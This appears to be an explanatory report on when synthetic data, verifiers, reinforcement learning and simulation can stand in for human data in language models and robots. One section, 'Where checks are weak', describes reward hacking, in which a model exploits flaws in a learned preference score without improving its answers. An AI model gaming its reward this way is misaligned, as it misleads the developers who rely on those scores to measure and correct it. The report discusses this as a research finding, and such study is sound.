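| Synthetic share of each new batch | Increase in total data |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10^15 times |

Recognizing generated samples is therefore most valuable when they are in the majority. In simulations with about a million samples, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, removing every synthetic sample helped about as much as having a thousand times more data. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly on small photographs. The model improved faster with more real images, as predicted, but when a large share of the images was synthetic, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

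The theory also makes rare cases seem easier to recover than they are in text. A model can recover the rare values of a bell curve from common data because they follow from the curve's center and width. But a rare fact in a text collection usually doesn't follow from the common ones, and a steady supply of new human text won't restore it if that text never repeats it.

*When Models Don't Collapse*, a 2025 paper by Barzilai and Shamir, guarantees that training on accumulated data avoids collapse, but only for a limited number of rounds that depends on the sample size. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that such guarantees require the model family to meet certain mathematical conditions, and that stability also depends on the quality of the first model and the growth of the dataset. A poor first model's errors carry over to all later models.

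Two studies examine diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. In both, each round of training uses fresh real data and the current model's output, but no data from earlier rounds. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that with 10% fresh data, errors built up and the generated samples spread out away from the real ones. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) traces a steady drift to a single cause, cutting the diffusion process short (truncation). These results don't contradict Turgeman and Tirer's, because their method keeps all the old data and has no such built-in error.

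Training each generation of models on the previous generation's output can even make the data more structured. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simple linear networks that settle on a well-structured dataset over successive generations instead of degrading. The theory still needs to be extended to nonlinear networks, which include all language models.

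### How selection adds information

Most of these studies train on whatever the model generates. Developers can instead train only on output that passes a verifier, which is any procedure for distinguishing good output from bad. Checking an answer is often much easier than generating one. For example, finding the factors of 8633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication.

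A verifier is a second source of information, so X in the data processing inequality has to include it. Choosing the best of 50 answers adds at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The verifier determines what the model can learn from those bits. A laboratory test depends on the outside world, so it can add facts that no document contains. A proof checker contains only the rules of logic, so it adds no such facts, but it can pick out true consequences that the generator could not reliably identify.

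Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier has to be. Their generator labels examples with one of two answers and is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Out of all the labels, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and kept, and a share pψ is wrong and kept. Correct labels are in the majority if:

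(1 − p)φ > pψ

which is the same as p < p\*, where p\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier with unlimited data, accuracy changes abruptly at the error rate p\*. The classifier trained on the kept labels is always right below p\* and always wrong above it. With no verifier, φ and ψ are equal, so p\* is 50%. With a perfect verifier, ψ is zero, so p\* is 100%.

An imperfect verifier can help a lot. Suppose the generator is wrong 70% of the time, and the verifier keeps 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. From every 100 labels, it keeps 27 correct and 14 wrong, so about two-thirds of the kept labels are correct, up from 30% before selection. The threshold p\* for this verifier is 82%, above the generator's 70% error rate. The all-or-nothing result depends on unlimited data and only two possible answers. With limited data, accuracy changes more gradually.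 In one simulation with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples gave a better classifier than training on more.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small language model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers associated with a matrix. They then had it produce up to 50 answers per problem and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values.

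| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A single answer, built from the most probable token at each step | 20.2% |
| The model's preferred answer out of 50 | 19.2% |
| The best answer out of 50 | 60.4% |

The model could produce good answers three times as often as it could recognize them. Without a verifier, a new model trained on 10 million of the first model's single answers did worse than the first model, despite having 50 times as much data. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the first.

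They then let some wrong answers through at random. The new model still matched the first at a p\* of about 0.65, where the verifier kept roughly 54% of the wrong answers. The formula suggests a stricter threshold of about 0.8, since the first model was wrong 80% of the time. The new model may still have learned something from answers just outside the 1% margin. The experiment doesn't measure how much effort checking takes, because the verifier compared each answer with the known solution.

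Checking is harder when there is no single correct answer. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of news articles with summaries by professionals. It then summarized all the articles, and they tried three ways of choosing summaries for further training:

- When they kept the summaries closest to the professional ones, the best eighth trained a better model than the full set of professional summaries did.
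- When they kept the summaries that Llama 2 itself found most predictable, the new model was better than the original Llama 2 generator.
- When the newer Llama 3 chose, the result was about the same as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 writes better summaries.

A model's own ability is therefore a poor guide to its value as a verifier. That value depends on how much more often it keeps a particular generator's good outputs than its bad ones, which p\* measures before any training. Llama 2's success in choosing its own examples also depended on outside data, since it could choose from many articles it hadn't trained on.

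Selection can also reduce variety, and checking answers for correctness doesn't reveal which topics are missing. A verifier that accepts only familiar-looking answers removes rare ones faster than random sampling does, and *Screening Collapse* cites evidence that biased selection speeds up collapse.

### When synthetic data teaches something new

Together, the theory and the experiments suggest these conditions:

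- **The data must contain patterns that the model can learn but could not have worked out with its own compute.** Of the three cellular automata, only rule 54 met this condition. EntiGraph's essays about the links between facts probably met it too, since Llama 3 learned much more from them than from the original books.
- **A source document or a verifier must limit errors.** Unchecked answers made the eigenvalue model worse even in very large numbers. In SynPro, scoring rewrites for agreement with the source page roughly doubled the share of the gap that they closed.
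- **The verifier must suit the generator.** Llama 3 was a poor judge of Llama 2's summaries, while a verifier that let through half of the wrong eigenvalues was still good enough.
- **The original data must stay in the mix.** Accumulation kept the error within limits in regression and in small language models, and replacement did not. If later training data contains generated text that nobody can identify, new human data must keep arriving too, preferably as the majority.
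- **Generation must cover rare cases on purpose.** Random sampling loses them first. Starting from many different documents helps, and the more varied word problems from SmolLM2 trained better models than Qwen's more polished ones.

Even when all of these conditions hold, some things are out of reach:

- **Unrecorded facts about the world.** A model can't find out how much rain fell on a field where nobody measured it, unless other records imply the answer. The same is true of a drug's effect that nobody has tested. Someone has to take the measurement or run the test.
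- **Details that the data has already lost.** If a collection no longer contains a rare case and the generator never learned it, no amount of rewriting will restore it.
- **Reliable judgments where no good check exists.** A model can write a thousand forecasts of next year's election, but nobody can pick out the accurate ones until the votes are in.

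## When can trial and error replace human examples?

Besides filtering text for a later model, a verifier can score a model's own attempts at a task in reinforcement learning. Training makes the better attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again. These attempts are synthetic data, so a developer with suitable tasks and a reliable check can use compute to generate more of them, without anyone showing the model how to do the task.

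### Learning from games

For example, AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without human games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses both to search ahead from each position. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the next games are better training data. The rules of the game act as the verifier. The program also always faces an opponent about as strong as itself, so wins never become too rare to learn from.

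This took a lot of compute. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 TPU-years, meaning the work of one TPU, Google's own AI chip, for 41 years. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 years' work for a single GPU, the most common kind of AI chip. Wu's program, KataGo, surpassed ELF after only 1.4 GPU-years, a 50-fold saving. (The saving is relative to ELF, since AlphaZero ran on different chips.)

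KataGo needed less compute in large part because it learned more from each game. A single win or loss after hundreds of moves gives the network little information about where it went wrong. KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point at the end, so misjudging a corner produced a large error for the points in that corner. On most turns it searched only briefly, which let it finish more games with the same compute. Some of these changes apply only to Go, but others could help in other domains. The compute needed to replace human examples therefore depends heavily on the algorithm.

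### From games to language models

A language model has no opponent to set its tasks, so they have to come from somewhere else. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. They started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

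A = (r − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Apart from a reward for correct formatting, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

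R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, 512 per step, but went through its set of questions only 1.6 times. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. People supplied the questions and the means of checking the answers, but the model generated all the reasoning it learned from.

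This stage took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

### The cost of an accepted example

If a share p of attempts passes the check, a developer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one that passes:

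compute per accepted example = (compute per attempt + compute per check) / p

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, an attempt takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If checking takes almost no compute, the formula gives:

| Share of attempts that pass | Compute per accepted example (FLOP) | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
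| 50% | 4 × 10^15 | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 2 × 10^16 | 19% |
| 1% | 2 × 10^17 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10^18 | 98% |

Hard tasks therefore take a lot of compute, and no amount of compute produces an example if the model never succeeds. Checking each attempt can also take a long time, which is why Guo and colleagues made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering.

Training changes p. At the start, R1-Zero needed about 6.4 attempts for each correct AIME answer, and by the end it needed 1.3, although the later attempts were longer. But a model learns nothing more from a question it always answers correctly. Khatri and colleagues got better final results by dropping questions once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. The most useful tasks are those the model solves only some of the time, and these change as it improves.

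A shortage of such tasks limits how much compute a developer can usefully spend. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide compute among more attempts per problem, more problems at a time and more rounds of training. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. It reached 512 with 6,000 fairly easy problems but stopped at 256 with 500 problems, where making 512 attempts at each led to overfitting. The best number also levelled off sooner on hard problems, because many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved.

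### Proofs a computer can check

In mathematics, a developer can generate the tasks as well as the attempts. AlphaProof, described by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Few problems existed in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of the same problem.

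The system often made translation errors. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly on the first try. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it, and Lean could check the result either way. Translation errors therefore did less harm than errors in ordinary questions, where a wrong answer key rewards wrong answers.

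Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning run. AlphaProof also relied on human work beyond the original problems. It had pretrained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean.

For the hardest problems, the system generated hundreds of thousands of variants of a single problem and trained on those before trying the original again. These are its results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry:

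| Compute per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% |

Using 360,000 times as much compute raised the share by 25 percentage points. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, training for two to three days on variants of each one. Together with a separate system for geometry, it earned a silver medalist's score.

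### Returns to more compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how accuracy rises with reinforcement learning compute. For a fixed model and set of problems, they fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out of training, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the paper's best method. At that value, twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain and four times C_mid gives 94%.

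The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Their best method had a ceiling of about 61%, the highest of the methods they tested.

Changing the method or the model can raise the ceiling. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer attempts slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. A much larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The curve therefore describes how far one model can get with one method and one set of problems, and developers can improve all three.

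Results in board games have also been predictable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which playing strength rose steadily with training compute. In its own experiments, the best model size, batch size and learning rate followed power laws in compute. Self-play has an advantage over a fixed list of questions because it keeps producing new positions at the right level of difficulty.

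### Does this training add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has already taught, its results still depend on the supply of pretraining data. One argument for this view is that, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. Those are the problems that would require a new ability.

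Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problems they solve at least once. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts. In these cases, training made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

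Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find the individual choices behind the gain, they let the original model write its answers but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

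The original model could evidently write much of the answer itself once it started well. But each borrowed token affects everything the model writes afterward, so a few choices can matter a lot. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices, and neither did using the original model's own first choice at the same points.

There is also evidence that training can extend what a model can do. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained one of their models on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved. The training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Across 240 questions, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

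That last figure is weak evidence of new strategies. A strategy the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model, that training can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving a model's simple skills can give it new abilities, because it can then combine those skills into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in only 0.6% of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem in 60% of attempts.

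The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. For a developer, a solution that appears once in a million attempts is almost as useless as one that never appears. AlphaZero began with random play, so trial and error can build skills without human data. Whether it can do the same for language models depends on having enough tasks of increasing difficulty for the model to succeed sometimes at every stage, starting from what it can do after pretraining.

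### Where checks are weak

Skills learned on checkable tasks transfer unevenly to others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained their two models on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems for one model improved its programming but not its performance on everything else. Gains were also uneven for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. One stage of reinforcement learning, mostly on reasoning, raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general responses, only from 50.1% to 55.8%.

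Developers could instead apply reinforcement learning directly to writing, advice or other tasks with no definite answer. A common method is to train a second model to predict which responses people prefer and use its predictions as the score. The first model can then learn to exploit flaws in the predictions without improving its responses, which researchers call reward hacking. Guo and colleagues saw this during large-scale training, so they used only rule-based checks for reasoning. In the final stage of training R1, they used preference scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

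For tasks without a reliable check, Guo and colleagues still had people create examples, and they limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. More compute wouldn't have made up for the lack of a reliable check, because a model that makes more attempts has more chances to find flaws in the scoring. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) adds that when a language model judges the answers, its competence limits how well it can score them.

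Trial and error can make some progress on tasks without definite answers. One approach breaks quality down into specific criteria that a language model can grade. *SCOPE* (2026) reports gains on open-ended tasks from training models on tasks they generate themselves. In creative writing, SCOPE beat reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts with all three models tested, by up to 7.4 points. Training on the existing prompts made two of those models worse than they were before it. So people may not always have to write the prompts, but the results still depend on how well the grading reflects good writing.

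### Generating the tasks too

Once a model can easily generate answers, the scarce inputs are the tasks, the settings in which to attempt them and reliable ways to score the results. Guo and colleagues concluded that progress depends more on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute than on large-scale human annotation. Developers are now trying to generate the questions and verifiers as well.

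In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both set and solve programming tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. For example, a program might double each number in a list and keep the results above 10, turning 3, 6 and 8 into 12 and 16. The model then tries to work out the output, a possible input, or the program from the other two. The computer checks the answer by running code.

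The model also earns a reward for setting useful tasks:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Here s is the share of the model's attempts that solve the task. A task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. This pushes the model to set tasks it can solve only occasionally.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests by 10.9 points, and that of a version specialized in code by 15.2 points. The code version's average across mathematics and programming was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier system trained on human-selected problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The name "Absolute Zero" refers only to this stage, since all the models had already been pretrained on human text.

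In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that dependence too. Starting from random weights, one model writes programs and another learns to predict their output. The researchers call this an initial proof of concept and test whether performance on natural data improves predictably with more compute. Even if it does, a model can't use such programs to learn facts like who discovered insulin.

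*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several other systems that generate tasks without running code to check the answers. In R-Zero, a model writes mathematics questions and earns a reward when the solver is uncertain of the answer. Agent0 adds software tools and treats the solver's most common answer as correct, which can reinforce a mistake the solver makes consistently.

Without outside information, these systems tend to run out of useful tasks. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, says that self-play often stalls near the limits of what the original model knows. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that models tend to generate familiar, tidy tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones. Judging difficulty is also hard when nothing can check the answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a finding that self-play collapses by default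 if either the filtering of tasks or the link between the score and reality fails.

One remedy is to draw tasks from documents. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a system called SPICE, in which a model reads a document and writes a problem based on it, then tries to solve the problem in another role. This makes the tasks more varied, but the system again depends on human text.

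Models that use computers need environments to practise in, such as working software with a fault to repair. *Agent World Model* (2026) calls varied environments scarce and expensive to scale, and several groups now generate them. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which one AI agent sets up the software, another writes the tests, and a third writes the problem statement. In another method, agents break a working system so that a model can practise repairing it.

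The number of generated environments has grown quickly. Agent World Model made 1,000, each with a database, so a program can check whether a model changed the right records. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), daVinci-Env built more than 45,000 from over 10,000 collections of code. Scores on a test of repairing real software rose by about the same amount each time the number of environments doubled. These environments still depend on natural data, because people wrote the original code.

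Generating an environment can take little compute. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four methods for making command-line tasks, and each used between 2.27 million and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, or about 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per environment. That is less than the 32,768-token limit for a single attempt in R1-Zero's early training. It is harder to make tests that score the work correctly and tasks that are the right difficulty for the current model. *SPADE* (2026) tries to keep the difficulty right by training the model that designs environments alongside the model that solves them.

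Developers can also build environments by asking a model to reproduce existing human-written software, since the original shows what the finished program should do. Forethought expects this to become harder once models surpass the best human work, because there will be no better program to copy. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. But it also finds that reinforcement learning on some tasks still seems to help little with others. If that continues, developers who want to automate AI research may have to build environments for most parts of the job.

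## Does simulation remove the need for real-world data in robots and cars?

A language model that practices repairing software trains on the same kind of material it will later work with, but a simulated kitchen only approximates a real one, so a robot can succeed in the simulator and fail on a real counter. Robot data is also scarce. People have published trillions of words online, but almost nobody has recorded the joint movements and forces needed to fold a shirt, so developers must either collect such data on physical machines or generate it. Hwang predicted in 2018 that simulation would let compute replace data wherever it was realistic enough.

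### What developers still record

The most direct way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while the robot records its camera images and movements. Every hour of data requires both a person and a robot. A handheld gripper with sensors records similar movements without the robot, but as *MolmoB0T* (2026) points out, the amount of data still grows only in proportion to human effort. Developers also have people wear cameras as they work, and use software to estimate the wearers' hand positions from the video.

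Two robot models from November 2026 used all three sources. The figures for Nvidia's GR00T 2 come from *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The other figures come from *Gravis* (2026).

| Hours of recordings | GR00T 2 | Gravis |
|---|---|---|
| Video from people's own viewpoint | 403,000 | 267,000 |
| Handheld grippers | 10,000 | 82,000 |
| Robots | 23,500 | 22,000 |

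Robots supplied only 5% to 6% of the hours, but 22,000 hours is still two and a half years of nonstop operation.

More human video continues to help. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes EgoScale, an experiment with a robot hand that has 22 movable joints. Increasing the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours raised average task completion from 0.30 to 0.71, or almost 0.1 per doubling. The robot supplied only about 4 hours of data, and another 50 hours came from people wearing gloves and cameras arranged to match the robot's. According to 易, more human video also raised GR00T 2's score on Nvidia's measure of progress across 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. Both models clearly had room to benefit from more recordings, but neither result shows what the same money would have achieved if spent on compute.

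### Simulated physics

A physics simulator uses the shape, mass, joints and friction of objects to calculate how they move. Some of these values are always slightly wrong, so developers vary them, along with the lighting, textures and camera positions, from one simulated attempt to the next. This technique, called domain randomization, stops the policy (the model that turns camera images into movements) from relying on conditions that hold only in the simulator.

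*MolmoB0T* is the largest test of this approach on real robots covered here. It used 1.7 million demonstrations generated in a collection of more than 200,000 simulated indoor scenes. A scripted planner, given the exact position of every object, tried different grasps and movements until it succeeded. The resulting policy, MolmoBot, was trained without any real robot data. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials of picking up and placing objects on real tables, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a robot model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data.

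Much of that lead came from MolmoBot's design. A model with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded 46.5% of the time when trained on the same simulated data. Its 7-point lead over π0.5 could be chance, with 120 trials per model. Even so, the older design trained only in simulation did about as well as the newer one trained on thousands of hours of recordings.

MolmoBot still depended on real-world data. Its vision and language components had already been trained on a large collection of real images and text, so it didn't have to learn what a mug looks like in simulation. Opening doors was harder than moving objects. A version trained for doors grasped the handle in 4 of 9 real trials and opened the door in 2, although hardware faults interfered.

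Smaller simulated datasets have produced weaker results. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 35% on a real robot arm, with ten trials per task. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) reports that policies trained only in a simulator failed most of its real-world tasks.

Simulation has a longer record in walking and balance. *Practice Makes Precise*, an Nvidia article (Docca, 2026), describes it as the established way to teach robots to walk, roll and hop. According to Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026), Agility Robotics used Nvidia's simulators to train the whole-body control of its humanoid robot Digit, which now works for the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler. This is a customer story rather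 than a controlled test, but it involves robots at work.

### Pushing a block across a table

Physical contact is much harder to simulate than appearance. Suppose a robot has to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. How the block slides and turns depends on friction and on how its weight is spread over the table, neither of which a camera can see. A small error in predicting the turn can leave the robot pushing from the wrong side.

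Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, measured how much simulation helps a robot learn to push an object across a flat surface. A person teleoperated the robot to produce the real demonstrations, and a planner generated 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. They tested each policy 20 times on the real robot.

| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data alone | Best result with simulated data added |
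|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 150 | 20 | slightly fewer |

Adding up to 2,000 simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones helped almost as much as adding 100 more real ones. But success fell sharply as the share of real data approached zero. In a larger set of tests, which used a second simulator in place of the real world, the gains from more simulated data eventually levelled off, and only more "real" data raised the limit on performance.

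The results suggest that accurate physics matters more than realistic images for this kind of task, so better graphics would not close this gap. Perfectly matched images made the policy worse, because the same scene required different movements in the simulator and in the target setting, and the policy needed some way to tell the two apart. It did better when the researchers labelled the data by setting.

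Simulators are improving on this point. Docca reports that Nvidia's latest tools can model cables, cloth and the way a strawberry deforms in a robot's grip, and that they trained a simulated hand up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version. These claims don't show how often a real robot succeeds in handling such objects.

### Self-play on the road

A self-driving car also has to follow the same conventions as human drivers, whereas a strong move in Go is strong against any opponent. If copies of one policy control every car in a simulation, they can all learn to drive on the wrong side of the road and still rarely crash. An earlier system, GIGAFLOW, learned to drive naturally through self-play without human demonstrations, but its developers had to tune nine parts of the reward by hand.

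Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced that tuning with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate the recordings. They then trained a new policy from scratch by self-play. Each car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and a penalty kept its choices close to the anchor's:

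total loss = self-play loss + 0.075 × (difference between the anchor's and the policy's action probabilities)

Self-play simulated 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a single consumer GPU. The researchers then tested the policy in 10,000 new traffic scenes in which every other road user followed a recorded path. SMART, the comparison system, learned mainly by imitation.

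| Training method | Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% |

The policy learned to drive well through self-play, and the human data mostly showed it how people drive. Driving among the recorded road users, the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, compared with 97% for the policy trained by self-play with that anchor. Self-play alone also reached 97%, but its cars drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. With the anchor, they kept longer following distances, gave way at intersections and took an average of 64 steps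 to finish a trip instead of 38. At-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from about 50 to about 1 in the 10,000 scenes, but the share of cars that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

The simulator also used natural data beyond the 30 minutes. It took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 nine-second scenes, 125 hours in total, that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had recorded. The scenes mattered a great deal. With the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%.

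All of these tests were in simulation. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the car, and the policy received a clean list of positions and speeds instead of camera images. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the policy's at-fault collision rate rose to 2.6%. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how well these results carry over to real roads.

### Worlds that a model generates

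Developers can also train a network, called a world model, on video to predict what a robot's or car's sensors would show next. It can produce scenes that nobody has programmed, but it learns how objects move only from its training recordings. Small errors also build up from frame to frame, until the image of a firm grip turns into noise. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a way around this that Nvidia now offers. In one of its new Cosmos 3 models, an ordinary physics simulator calculates the contacts and the network only turns the result into realistic camera images. Another Cosmos 3 model predicts the images directly from the robot's joint commands.

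Generated video has to be paired with actions before a robot can learn from it. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) explains that Nvidia's DreamGen generates videos of a robot doing a task, then estimates the movements that would have produced them. Nvidia trained its first GR00T model on about 300,000 generated sequences, along with simulated and real data, according to *GR00T N1* (2025). The sequences totaled 827 hours, or about 10 seconds each.

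Claims about this technology have gone further than the evidence supports. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* described Cosmos 3 as replacing costly real-world data collection. Five months later, Nvidia disclosed about 436,500 hours of pretraining data for GR00T 2, all of it recordings of people or robots. Nvidia used Cosmos as the base model for GR00T 2, not as a source of that data.

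That combination reduces how much data each new task requires. In Nvidia's tests on 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five, which amounted to less than three minutes of robot data. 易 cautions that Nvidia ran these experiments itself and that reliable long-term work in complex factories is still some way off.

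Other groups have measured the effect of generated data on real robots more directly:

- In *GeniWorld* (2026), adding 130 generated demonstrations to 25 real ones raised the success rate from 40.8% to 69.0%. People steered the robot through generated scenes to create new movements, so the method saved robot time more than human time.
- In *Grounded-Dreamer*, two policies trained on a few real demonstrations succeeded only 8.6% and 14.3% of the time. With generated data added, they matched or beat policies trained on 50 real demonstrations.
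- In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), generated data improved an existing policy almost as much as real data did, and using both raised the success rate by 11% over real data alone.
- In *DexTouch-WM* (2026), researchers replaced half of 200 real demonstrations involving touch with generated ones. The benefit depended on the policy and the task, even when the generated sequences looked right.

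The world models in these studies learned from real recordings too. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) used 200 to 500 real demonstrations for each of its four real-robot tasks.

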